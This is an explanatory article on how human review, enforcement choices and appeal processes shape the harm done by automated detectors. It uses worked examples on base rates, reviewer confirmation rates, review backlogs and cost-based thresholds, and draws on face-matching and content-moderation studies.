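# How human review and enforcement shape the harm done by automated detection systems

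## What happens between an automated alert and a harm to a person?

Automated detection systems are computer programs that sort people, items or events into suspect and not suspect. Social networks use them to check posts and pictures, police forces use them to check faces in the street, and banks and welfare agencies use them to check payments and claims. The program, or detector, usually gives each case a score. When the score is high enough, the detector issues an alert, which marks the case for attention. Practitioners also call an alert a flag, a match or a hit.

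An alert does little harm until someone acts on it, such as when a company closes an account, an officer stops a passer-by or an agency demands money back. The harm also depends on whether anyone checks the alert first and whether the person affected gets the decision reversed. Two organisations can therefore use the same detector, with the same error rate, and do very different amounts of harm.

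### One photograph, five stages

In a hypothetical case, Nadia photographs a rash on her young son's body because a doctor asked to see it, and her phone copies the picture to an online storage service. The company running the service uses an image filter to look for child sexual abuse material.

The first stage is detection. These filters use two techniques, both of which Google describes in its public account of its own practice. Hash matching turns a picture into a digital fingerprint and compares it with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images. Artificial intelligence looks for abuse images that nobody has catalogued. Nadia's picture is new, so its fingerprint is not on the list. The AI filter gives it a score of 0.93 out of 1, which is above the company's limit of 0.90, so an alert goes out.

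Next, a person reviews the alert. The reviewer sees the picture but not the doctor's message. If the reviewer rejects the alert, the matter ends and Nadia never hears of it. The share of alerts that reviewers uphold is called the confirmation rate. It needs separate figures for true and false alerts, because a reviewer who upholds every alert confirms all the true ones but catches none of the mistakes.

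Nadia's reviewer upholds the alert. In the third stage, enforcement action, the company disables her account and reports her to the authorities. This is a wrongful action because she broke no rule. The company could have chosen a milder response. Google's responses, for example, range from an educational warning to restricted access to some services to a disabled account. Google sends its reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material, or to other authorities, and NCMEC forwards them to police.

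The fourth stage is the consequences, which extend beyond what the company decided. Nadia cannot read her email and misses a deadline, and a detective opens a file on her. The last stage is redress, which covers appeal, reversal and compensation. Nadia explains about the doctor, and a second reviewer may restore her account, but the police handle their file separately. Google now reviews up to two appeals in such cases and closes any later ones.

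The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) recounts how two fathers went through nearly all of this in February 2021. Mark, in San Francisco, and Cassio, in Houston, had each photographed a son's infection for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, its staff did not stop the cases, and the company disabled both accounts and reported both men. Google's head of child safety operations later said that the reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's photos, and that a further search of his account had found a family video that the company also considered problematic. Police investigated both fathers and cleared them. Cassio's case was settled by corroboration, meaning evidence that does not depend on the detector's output. He showed a detective his messages with the paediatrician, which had existed from the start. Google nevertheless stood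 by its decisions and restored neither account.

### Names for the errors

A detector that sorts cases into two groups can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | The picture shows abuse | The picture is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| The filter issues an alert | True positive | False positive (Nadia's photograph) |
| The filter issues no alert | False negative | True negative |

A detector issues an alert when a score exceeds a set threshold. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson for programmers, gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email 0.99 and another 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter treats both as spam, and with a threshold of 0.95, it catches only the first. Raising the threshold generally reduces false positives and increases false negatives. Where the scores of innocent and guilty cases overlap, no threshold eliminates both kinds of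 error, so somebody has to decide which is worse.

Three further terms are easy to confuse. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that receive an alert. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all the cases checked that really are what the detector looks for. If the base rate is very low, there are so many innocent cases that even a tiny false positive rate can produce more false alerts than true ones. Accuracy, the share of all cases that the detector gets right, is misleading here. Google notes in a companion lesson that if the target makes up 1% of cases, a program that never issues an alert is 99% accurate.

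Precision can also describe actions instead of alerts, and the two figures may differ because review comes between them. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), annotators labelled posts from the social network Bluesky by hand, using Bluesky's own categories. They judged 2.7% of randomly chosen posts unsafe, which is a base rate. Among posts that Bluesky's moderation service had already acted on, they judged 83.7% unsafe, which is the precision of those actions on the annotators' reading of the rules. The digital rights group EFF cites figures from LinkedIn that show much lower precision. In the second half of 2021, LinkedIn counted 75 accounts reported to European authorities over files that matched known abuse material, and manual review confirmed such material in only 31 of them.

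### What a benchmark leaves out

A benchmark is a standard test in which evaluators run a detector on cases whose answers they already know and count the errors. It normally covers only detection. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, separates four things that people tend to confuse: a model's answers on the benchmark, the output of a product built on the model, the work after human review, and the consequences under some policy. The benchmark score measures only the first. Reynolds argues that one cannot simply combine a good benchmark result with a good study of reviewers, because the two may cover different systems or different kinds of cases.

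Face recognition is a good example of the gap between detection errors and harm because its tests are unusually careful. NIST, the US standards institute, evaluates algorithms submitted by developers, not the finished products customers buy. In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested software that compares passers-by with a police watchlist. At a threshold used in some police deployments and with 18,000 faces on the list, the software recognised 89% of the listed people who walked past and raised a false alert on about 1 in 5,700 of the others. With 1,800 faces on the list, the false alert rate fell to about 1 in 57,000. So even the detection error rate depends on how the police set up the system. The evaluation covered "algorithmic outcomes only" and excluded the operators' judgement.

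That omission matters because equally accurate detectors can differ in how hard their output is to check. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 volunteers pairs of faces, most of them false matches by one of four commercial algorithms. The algorithms were comparably accurate, but the rate at which reviewers accepted false matches varied nearly twofold between them. According to Edakoth and colleagues, buyers have largely chosen products by benchmark accuracy, which would have made these four look similar. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, call the broader problem deployment bias. Developers build and test a system as if it acted alone, but institutions then give its output to human decision-makers, who may use it in ways that nobody tested.

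### Four ways to connect an alert to an action

In the simplest arrangement, the alert triggers the action and nobody reviews it. Spam filters move messages to another folder this way, and few people mind because the messages are still there. The same arrangement can also result from neglect. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), many of them processed the notices without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy.

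Google says that a person looks at each newly identified abuse image before the company acts. This review can stop a false alert before it does harm, but it takes staff time, and a dangerous item may stay in place until someone reviews it. The value of the review depends on whether reviewers are willing to disagree with the software. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, makes them less likely to do so.

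Many platforms act first and review only on appeal. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), writing from inside Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, report in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that automated systems now decide essentially every eligible item unless the law requires human review. Staff have moved from deciding cases to measuring quality on samples. A wrongly removed post is therefore reviewed individually mainly if its author appeals, and some removals cannot be appealed. This makes the number of successful appeals only a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. On the discussion site Reddit, volunteer moderators correct some automated errors. *The Gray Area* (2026) examined cases in which moderators had taken contradictory actions on the same comment. Bots took part in 46% of them, and human moderators typically reversed the bots' initial decisions. Because the study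 covers only disputed cases, it does not give the bots' overall error rate.

The fourth arrangement sends the alert straight to people in the field. With live face recognition, a camera picks out a passer-by and nearby officers receive the match while the person is still walking. They can compare two faces on a screen, but often they can find out more only by stopping the person, which is already an enforcement action. The EDPS briefing similarly notes that when officers later release a suspect whom a system identified, the human assessment may be correct but come after some of the harm.

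One organisation can use several of these arrangements at once. Meta (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate enforcement system that then deletes the post, reduces its reach or sends it to a human team.

### The kinds of harm

The most visible harm comes from the action itself, and that harm can be greater than the organisation realises. Mark lost his emails, his contacts and the record of his son's first years. His phone plan was also with Google, so he lost his number, and without it he could not receive the security codes for his accounts elsewhere.

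Delay hurts people even when the final decision is right. If a bank freezes a payment by mistake and releases it two weeks later, the money comes too late for rent due in the first week. Cassio was buying a house when his email account was closed, and his mortgage broker was suspicious of the sudden change of address until his estate agent vouched for him.

Being checked also harms people who are then cleared, and counts of wrongful bans or arrests do not include this harm. San Francisco police obtained a warrant for everything in Mark's Google account, including his searches, messages and location history. EFF points out that such a search may turn up unrelated wrongdoing that nobody had suspected.

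Some losses remain even after the mistake is corrected. Mark sent Google the police report that found no crime, but the company still refused his appeal and later told him it would permanently delete his account. He decided a lawsuit was probably not worth the $7,000 it might cost.

Missed harm is damage that a correct alert and a suitable response could have prevented. It can occur when the detector issues no alert, a reviewer wrongly dismisses a true one, or the people who receive it do nothing. The stakes are high in child protection, where NCMEC alerted authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims in 2021. That count includes the sons of Mark and Cassio, so not every child in it was in danger. A security specialist quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, also warns of "immense ramifications" when police face recognition software fails to identify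 someone on a watchlist. A higher threshold or a stricter reviewer spares some innocent people but may leave others unprotected.

### Why the same false alert can cost a minute or months

Suppose face recognition software wrongly matches a visitor to someone on a list of banned people. At a staffed entrance, a guard checks the visitor's identity card, sees a different name and lets the visitor in after a minute's delay.

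In a criminal investigation, the same mistake puts an innocent person on a list of candidates for further scrutiny. If detectives look for corroboration and find that the person was in another city, the matter can end there, perhaps without the person ever knowing. If they treat the match as an identification, they may arrest the person, as Detroit police did with Robert Williams in 2020 (Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher, 2025, *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores*). If a court then keeps the suspect in custody until somebody tests the evidence, that person can spend months in jail.

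The software made the same error each time, but the guard had independent evidence at hand before doing anything serious and could end the matter on the spot. A jailed suspect has to get the evidence to someone who can do the same. By then, the match may have passed from an analyst to a detective to a prosecutor, each with separate files and procedures, so a correction made by one may not reach the next. When Mark asked the investigator who had cleared him to tell Google, the investigator said he could do nothing.

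## How does a detector's error rate turn into a number of people harmed?

Suppose a social network checks 1,000,000 accounts for fraud. Offenders run 1,000 of them, and the other 999,000 belong to people who have broken no rule. The detector flags 95% of the offenders' accounts, and its false positive rate is 1%.

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of 999,000 innocent people, it produces 9,990 false alerts. If it also produces 950 true ones, only 8.7% of its 10,940 alerts are correct. These figures are invented, but they show the effect of a low base rate. The detector is right about 99% of innocent people, yet about nine in ten of its alerts are wrong. People tend to overlook the base rate when they reason in percentages, and *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) describes using counts instead, as this example does, as a known remedy.

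The base rate, meaning the share of tested people who are guilty, can matter more than the quality of the detector. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a report on whether US agencies should screen their staff with lie detectors, compared two uses of the same hypothetical test. If half of the criminal suspects tested were guilty, 81% of those who failed would be lying. If one in 1,000 employees tested were a serious offender, 0.4% of those who failed would be lying. The council used a simplified model and trusted only the rough size of its results. It also pointed out that nobody ever knows the true base rate in screening, so an organisation has to investigate a sample of its own alerts to learn what share of them are correct.

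### Adding the reviewer and the action

The number of innocent people who suffer an enforcement action depends on two more factors:

> expected wrongful actions = innocent cases × false positive rate × confirmation rate for false alerts × chance of action

"Expected" means the average over many repetitions. The chance of action is the share of upheld alerts that the organisation acts on. We assume for now that the company closes every account whose alert a reviewer upholds.

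With a strict reviewer, who upholds 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones, the company wrongly closes about 500 accounts (999,000 × 0.01 × 0.05). With a trusting reviewer, who upholds 99% of the true alerts and 40% of the false ones, it wrongly closes about 4,000. If the company keeps the trusting reviewer but buys a detector with half the false positive rate, it wrongly closes about 2,000, which is still four times as many as with the strict reviewer and the worse detector.

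| Detector and reviewer | False alerts | Wrongful closures | Offenders missed | Share of closures that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false positive rate, strict reviewer | 9,990 | about 500 | 145 | 63% |
| 1% false positive rate, trusting reviewer | 9,990 | about 4,000 | about 60 | 19% |
| 0.5% false positive rate, trusting reviewer | 4,995 | about 2,000 | about 60 | 32% |

The strict reviewer also lets more offenders go. The detector misses 50 whoever does the reviewing, but the strict reviewer then dismisses 95 true alerts, compared with about 10 for the trusting one.

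When a company acts on a smaller share of upheld alerts, it wrongly closes fewer accounts but leaves more offenders' accounts open. If the company acted on only one upheld alert in ten, the strict reviewer's 500 wrongful closures would fall to 50, but about 915 of the 1,000 offenders would keep their accounts.

### From a count of actions to an amount of harm

A count of wrongful actions treats an hour's suspension and a permanent ban as equal. To measure harm, each action needs a severity, meaning how bad it is per day, and a duration. The same sum needs a term for missed harm:

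> harm = (wrongful actions × severity × duration) + (missed cases × harm that a response would have prevented)

How long errors last can matter more than how many there are. Suppose that 400 of the strict reviewer's 500 victims get their accounts back after two days and the other 100 wait 60 days, for a total of 6,800 days of lost access. If the company with the trusting reviewer restored all 4,000 accounts within a day, its users would lose at most 4,000 days in total, even though eight times as many people would have had their accounts closed. Some damage, such as a missed deadline or a police file, does not end when the company reverses its decision, so it has to be added as a fixed amount per person.

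For the second term, suppose each of the 145 missed fraudsters cheats two people, which makes 290 victims. If half of the fraudsters would have opened new accounts the next day and carried on, closing their original accounts would have spared only 145 of them.

### When the reviewer and the detector fail on the same cases

The formula usually underestimates the number of people harmed if it combines, say, a 1% error rate from the detector's benchmark with a 5% error rate from a test in which reviewers judged randomly chosen accounts. In practice, reviewers see only the accounts that the software flagged, and the innocent ones among them may look guilty to a person too.

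The multiplication is correct only if each rate is a conditional probability, meaning that it describes the cases that reach that stage. The confirmation rate in the formula meets this condition because it is the share of this detector's false alerts that this reviewer upholds. The reviewer's general error rate can replace it only when the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the detector's.

When they are related, the product needs a correction. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the standard form:

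> chance that both are wrong = d × r + ρ × √(d(1 − d) × r(1 − r))

Here d is the detector's error rate on innocent accounts, and r is the error rate the reviewer would have if they judged all of those accounts. The correlation ρ is 0 when the two sets of errors are unrelated and rises as more of them fall on the same accounts. With d at 1%, r at 5% and ρ at 0, both are wrong about 0.05% of the time, which gives the earlier figure of 500 wrongful closures. Raising ρ to only 0.16 increases the rate to about 0.4%, or roughly 4,000 closures. The strict reviewer would still judge 95% of randomly chosen innocent accounts correctly, but would uphold about 40% of the detector's false alerts, as the trusting reviewer does.

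A detector and its human reviewer can make the same errors if the reviewer shares the biases of the people who labeled the training data. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) describe how people who label examples for hate speech detectors tend to perceive African American English as toxic. Detectors learn from those labels and often mark harmless posts in that dialect as abusive. A reviewer with the same perceptions is likely to uphold many of those false alerts.

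They can also come from the way the detector selects cases. A face search returns whoever in the database looks most like the wanted person, so a witness will find the result harder to judge than a random stranger. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) built photo line-ups around the innocent person who best matched the wanted person in collections of 500, 5,000 and 24,000 police photographs. With larger collections, participants picked the innocent person more often and were more confident about it. Similarly, Edakoth and colleagues found that reviewers caught fewer of the false matches that got past a stricter threshold.

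Replacing the human reviewer with a second AI system does not remove the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the errors of ten language models acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between pairs, so the ten together supplied about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The models were not reviewing accounts, but the correlation is higher than the 0.16 that did so much damage in the example. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models.

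A better detector can make the final decisions worse. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows this in a mathematical model of people who use AI advice. If the AI relies on evidence the person already has, its agreement adds little. People who do not realise this give the advice too much weight, in effect counting the same evidence twice.

The same reasoning applies to missed harm. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) models a radiologist reading breast X-rays with software that marks suspicious spots. It splits the cancers into easy and difficult cases and uses illustrative figures of a realistic size.

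| Type of cancer | Share of cancers | Software misses it | Radiologist misses it when the software did | Radiologist misses it when the software marked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 18% | 14% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 90% | 40% |

Overall, the radiologist misses 18.9% of the cancers. If engineers cut the software's misses on easy cancers by 90%, that figure falls only to 18.7%, because the radiologist finds almost as many of those cancers without help. The same improvement on difficult cancers, which are only a tenth of the total, lowers it to 17.1%. Even perfect software would leave it at 16.6%, because the radiologist sometimes dismisses a cancer that the software has marked.

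These radiologists look at every X-ray, so they can still find what the software missed. Reviewers who see only alerts would not find the 50 fraudsters whom the detector missed in the first example. Strigini and colleagues urge caution in using any such model to predict the effect of a large improvement, because people may become less attentive as the machine gets better, and the old confirmation rates would then no longer apply.

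### When alerts arrive faster than people can check them

The calculation so far has assumed enough review capacity to handle the alerts, but real organisations have far less. According to *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024), Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month in 2023 and had about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month.

Many platforms use two thresholds. TSPA, a professional association for people who work in online safety, gives the example of a hate speech detector that automatically removes posts scoring above 0.99 and sends those between 0.8 and 0.99 to a human reviewer. It lists review capacity as one of the factors that may determine where platforms set the thresholds.

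Tomorrow's backlog is today's backlog plus new alerts minus the number staff can review, with a minimum of zero. Suppose the social network repeats its check every month, producing 10,940 alerts that arrive at a rate of about 365 a day, and its staff can review 300 a day. The backlog grows by 65 alerts a day. After 30 days it holds 1,950 alerts, and a new one waits six and a half days for review. After a year, the wait is about 79 days.

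The company could hire more reviewers. It could also tell them to work faster, but if haste raised the strict reviewer's confirmation rate for false alerts from 5% to 10%, wrongful closures would double to about 1,000. The cheapest solution is to raise the threshold. Suppose that this lowers the detection rate from 95% to 90% and gives a false positive rate of 0.8%. The detector then produces 8,892 alerts a month, or about 296 a day, which the staff can just manage. It also misses 100 offenders instead of 50, because the company has too few reviewers and not because it has judged which error is worse. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes rules for institutions that review AI-generated material, likewise concludes that a backlog stays within bounds only if the institution limits what enters the queue.

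A review team that can just manage its alerts is still stretched too tight, because alerts come in bursts and reviewers cannot use a quiet morning to deal with an afternoon rush. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook used to plan its review work. In one simulated example, a change in assignments raised the share of time that reviewers were busy from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time to a decision rose about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343.

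Who the delay harms depends on what happens to the account or post in the meantime. If it stays up, the delay harms other users, so Facebook's simulator tracked how many people viewed each post while it waited. If the company closes accounts first and reviews them later, the delay harms their owners. Every false alert then wrongly closes an account, and review only shortens the closure. With a wait of six and a half days, the roughly 9,500 innocent owners whom the strict reviewer eventually clears lose about 62,000 days of access in a month, nine times the 6,800 days lost by the people whose closures the reviewer upheld.

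Lykouris and Weng argue that fixed thresholds waste reviewers' time, because the numbers of incoming posts and reviewers on duty keep changing. Under their alternative, a post goes to a reviewer only if the expected benefit outweighs the delay to other posts. Reviewers would therefore see more doubtful cases on quiet days than on busy ones. In simulations, this did considerably better than methods that ignored the queue. However, they assume reviewers are always right, so their model covers delay but not the shared errors discussed in the previous part.

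### How sure to be before acting

If staffing did not decide the threshold, the costs of the two errors could. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the reasoning. Let p be the probability that a particular account belongs to an offender. Closing it does harm only if the owner is innocent, so the expected cost of closing it is (1 − p) × the cost of a wrongful action. Leaving it alone does harm only if the owner is an offender, so the expected cost of doing nothing is p × the cost of a missed case. Acting is better when the first amount is smaller than the second. Rearranging gives the threshold:

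> act if p is greater than (cost of a wrongful action) ÷ (cost of a wrongful action + cost of a missed case)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a wrongful action is four times as bad as a missed case, the threshold is 80%. The detector may be the same in both situations, but the action that follows the alert differs. The table below sets the harm of a missed offender at 20 units and assigns invented harm values to four actions.

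| Action | Cost if the person is innocent | Probability of guilt needed |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1 | 5% |
| Temporary suspension | 20 | 50% |
| Permanent ban | 80 | 80% |
| Arrest | 1,980 | 99% |

By the table's thresholds, an average alert from the first example, with its 8.7% chance of being correct, would justify only a warning. An average alert upheld by the strict reviewer is correct 63% of the time, which would justify a suspension but not a ban. An arrest would need strong corroboration. The table's threshold for a warning is too low, though, because a warning stops fewer offenders than an arrest, and the harm counted for a missed case should include only what the particular action would have prevented. If a warning prevented a quarter of the harm, 5 units instead of 20, the threshold would rise to 17%, and an average unreviewed alert would no longer justify a warning.

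The answer also depends on whose costs are counted. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, because it may prevent further fraud. Refusing a legitimate one costs the bank $20, because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. For a $1,000 payment, the bank does best to refuse whenever the probability of fraud exceeds about 4%, so it would be rational to block a payment that is 95% likely to be legitimate. Suppose the payment was the customer's rent and a refusal costs the customer $300 in penalties. If the bank counted that loss as its own, the threshold would rise to 25%.

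All this requires real probabilities, and a detector's score may not be one. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the cases that score 0.8 are what the detector is meant to find. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) explains that calibrated scores let people adjust a threshold directly when base rates or the consequences of errors change, whereas uncalibrated scores often lead to poor decisions.

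A score that was accurate in the laboratory can become inaccurate when the base rate changes. In the hypothetical case of Nadia, who photographed her son's rash for a doctor, the filter gave her picture a score of 0.93. Suppose developers had trained the filter on a collection in which half of the pictures showed abuse, and that 0.93 was a correct probability for that collection. If only 1 in 1,000 pictures in actual use shows abuse, Elkan's formula for such shifts lowers the probability that her picture shows abuse from 93% to about 1.3%. The formula holds only if nothing else has changed. If users' innocent pictures also differ from those in the collection, the true figure could be higher or lower.

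### What the calculation leaves out

The formula counts the people an action is taken against and the people an action could have protected. It leaves out the 989,010 innocent account holders whom the company checked without raising an alert, although some may object to being searched. The National Research Council listed other drawbacks of screening employees: anxious staff may work less well, good candidates may not apply, and managers may relax other precautions because they trust the test. Screening may also deter some offenders, who never appear in a count of alerts.

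A total also doesn't show who bears the errors. Five hundred wrongful closures concentrated among the speakers of one dialect are a different problem from 500 spread over a million users. For this reason, Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018), in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*, treat accuracy as only one of four tests for automated decisions about people, alongside equal treatment, transparency, and privacy and free expression. The formula also treats each action as separate, but platforms often add up violations, so a second mistaken removal can do more harm than the first.

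The hardest problem is measuring the harm from both kinds of error on a common scale. Elkan notes that harm can be measured in lost time or the severity of an illness instead of money, but the threshold formula still needs both errors in the same unit. Nobody has a unit that covers a lost email account, a night in a cell and a child left with an abuser. Organisations still make the comparison whenever they set a threshold. If its scores are calibrated, a company that acts on scores of 0.90 or higher behaves as if one wrongful action were nine times as bad as one missed case.

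Stating the trade-off openly lets people debate it. In the first example, replacing the strict reviewer with the trusting one catches about 85 more offenders and closes about 3,500 more innocent accounts, or about 41 for each additional offender. Many people would reject that trade-off to catch sellers of fake handbags, and some would accept it to catch child abusers. The National Research Council considered such choices value judgements that science can inform but not settle, and thought elected officials or their appointees should make them.

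## Do human reviewers catch the detector's mistakes?

The strict reviewer in the fraud example upheld only 5% of false alerts. Most people in experiments do much worse. Psychologists have tested reviewers mainly on faces, because the experimenter then knows the right answer. Participants typically accepted between a fifth and a half of the false matches and also rejected many true ones. The most encouraging evidence comes from a child-welfare office, where staff could check the software's output against the case records.

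### Finding one face among eight

Passport offices and police forces often use face recognition as a search tool. An official submits a photograph, the software returns the most similar faces in a database, and the official decides whether any of them shows the same person. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested people on this task with real photographs from the Australian Passport Office, which runs such searches to catch applicants who already hold a passport under another name.

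Participants saw an applicant's photograph above eight faces that commercial software had selected from more than a million passport photographs. Half of the lists included an older photograph of the applicant, and the rest showed only strangers. Participants had to pick the matching face or say that none matched.

The 36 students in the first experiment were right on 45% of the lists for adult applicants and 39% of those for children, whose faces change faster. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) summarises the result, reporting that people found the applicant in only 45% of the lists that included an older photograph of them, and picked a stranger in 55% of the lists that did not. In a real passport office, picking a stranger would make an honest applicant look like someone with a second identity.

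The second experiment compared 48 untrained people with 24 passport officers, who checked about 60 such lists a day in their jobs. Everyone had 18 seconds per list. The untrained group got 47.6% right and the officers 48.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. Long-serving officers did no better than new ones. In an earlier study, *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), officers compared photographs with live people and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. In a separate comparison, they were no more accurate than students.

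Seven specialist facial examiners, who spend much of their day on detailed comparisons, did better than the other participants, getting 69.1% right. Nearly all of their advantage came from picking fewer wrong faces. They overlooked the applicant in a list about as often as everyone else did, so their skill would mainly protect innocent people. The group was small, though, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of training from that of talent, since people who are good at the work may be more likely to stay in it.

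The software in this study is more than ten years old, and current algorithms are far more accurate. But better software doesn't necessarily make the reviewer's task easier, because it also finds more convincing lookalikes. Longer lists make the task harder too. Argueta and colleagues describe an experiment in which Australian government face examiners checked lists of 10, 50 or 100 faces. With the longer lists, they made more false identifications and found fewer of the true matches. Michigan State Police considered a list of 243 faces in the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested.

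### How a verdict changes a judgement

The passport lists gave no verdict. Many other systems tell the reviewer what the software has concluded, and this changes what people conclude themselves.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper and asked how certain they were that each pair showed the same person. Some volunteers saw only the faces. The others also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", which was supposedly the decision of a computer or of another human. The experimenters had assigned the labels so that each pair was marked "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half. The labels therefore contained no information about whether the faces matched.

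| Label on the pair | Share of different-person pairs that people judged the same | Share of same-person pairs that people judged the same |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |

If the software is looking for a wanted person, the middle column shows how often people confirmed a false alert. They did so 25% of the time when the label supported the match and 17% of the time when the label contradicted it. This is a modest automation bias, because the label changed some judgements but not most.

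Researchers had suggested that such labels distract people from the faces. Howard and colleagues tested this by separating two influences on a reviewer's answers: how well the reviewer can tell matching faces from non-matching ones, and how much resemblance the reviewer demands before answering "same", which works like a detector's threshold. The labels had no measurable effect on reviewers' ability to tell matches from non-matches, but they raised or lowered the resemblance reviewers demanded. So people looked at the faces just as carefully but accepted weaker evidence for whatever the label had suggested.

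Labels attributed to a human had the same effect as labels attributed to a computer, although more volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify faces (18%) than a computer's (8%). A second reviewer who can see the first reviewer's decision therefore probably isn't judging independently. Telling reviewers to ignore the earlier decision may not help much either. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people followed the labels despite being told to ignore them.

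The algorithm influences people more when faces are harder to see. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with the lower half of one face in each pair digitally covered. Without masks, people accepted 16% of the false matches labelled "different people" and 21% of those labelled "same person". With masks, they accepted 13% and 33%, yet reported being as certain as before. In a second study with masked faces, telling people how often the algorithm was right made them aware that it could be wrong, which reduced the extra influence.

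*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two forms of automation bias: errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong alert despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the software gave no alert. Reviewers who see only alerts cannot correct a missing one, so they make errors of omission only when the software ranks or scores a real danger too low.

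### Ignoring a machine that is right

Carragher and Hancock found that reviewers are often less accurate than the software they check, because they also overrule correct answers. Automation bias alone doesn't explain this, since reviewers who only copied the software would match its accuracy.

Carragher and Hancock had participants judge 84 pairs of faces without help, then another 84 with a face recognition system's decision shown below each pair. The system had originally classified every pair correctly. To see whether people would catch mistakes, the researchers reversed its answers on the two pairs where its confidence was lowest. They truthfully told participants that the system was right 97.6% of the time.

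The 53 people who received this help improved from 75.5% to 83.5%, but they would have scored 97.6% by copying every answer. The average participant got about 14 pairs wrong. At most two of those mistakes can have come from believing the system, so at least 12 came from overruling it when it was right. On the pairs with wrong labels, people were less accurate than when they judged alone, so they trusted the system too much there.

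Carragher and Hancock varied the system in several further experiments, the first of which added a similarity score to each verdict.

| System | Accuracy of the system alone | People before they had help | People with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Verdict and similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Good system, accuracy stated | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Good system, accuracy not stated | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
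| Bad system, accuracy stated | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Bad system, accuracy not stated | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |

Neither the score nor the stated accuracy made a reliable difference. In the last row, a system that was little better than a coin toss did not lower participants' performance, even though the experimenters had told them only that it would be right on "most" pairs. The participants seem to have noticed that it was poor. So people can judge fairly well how good a system is overall and still be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong.

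In the last of the five experiments, one version of the system made errors only on pairs that at least 89% of people normally get right. Carragher and Hancock expected participants to catch these errors, accept the system's help on the hard pairs and so do better than both the system and unaided people. Participants fell short because they often let the easy errors through and again overruled many correct answers.

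Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a tool after seeing it make mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have found it mostly in forecasting, such as predicting sales or students' results, where even the best tool is often visibly wrong. Researchers have found automation bias mostly in diagnosis and in aircraft cockpits, where a right answer is available at the time. The face experiments contain some of both.

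How much reviewers should trust a detector depends on the precision of the alerts in their queue. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024), 160 people used a system that was right 95% of the time, and those who trusted automation more gained more from it. A few reached 100% accuracy, although the average participant still did worse than the system. But these results depend on how the experimenters chose the cases. In a balanced test, reviewers should accept nearly all the answers from a system that is right 95% of the time. In the fraud example, most alerts were false, so a reviewer who trusted each one because the detector was "99% accurate" would make thousands of mistakes.

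### When the answer is nearly always the same

White and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. At the error rates in their first experiment, 400 searches would produce about 220 false matches and have a less than even chance of catching the one fraud. No passport office could work like that, so officers presumably learn to answer "no match" almost every time.

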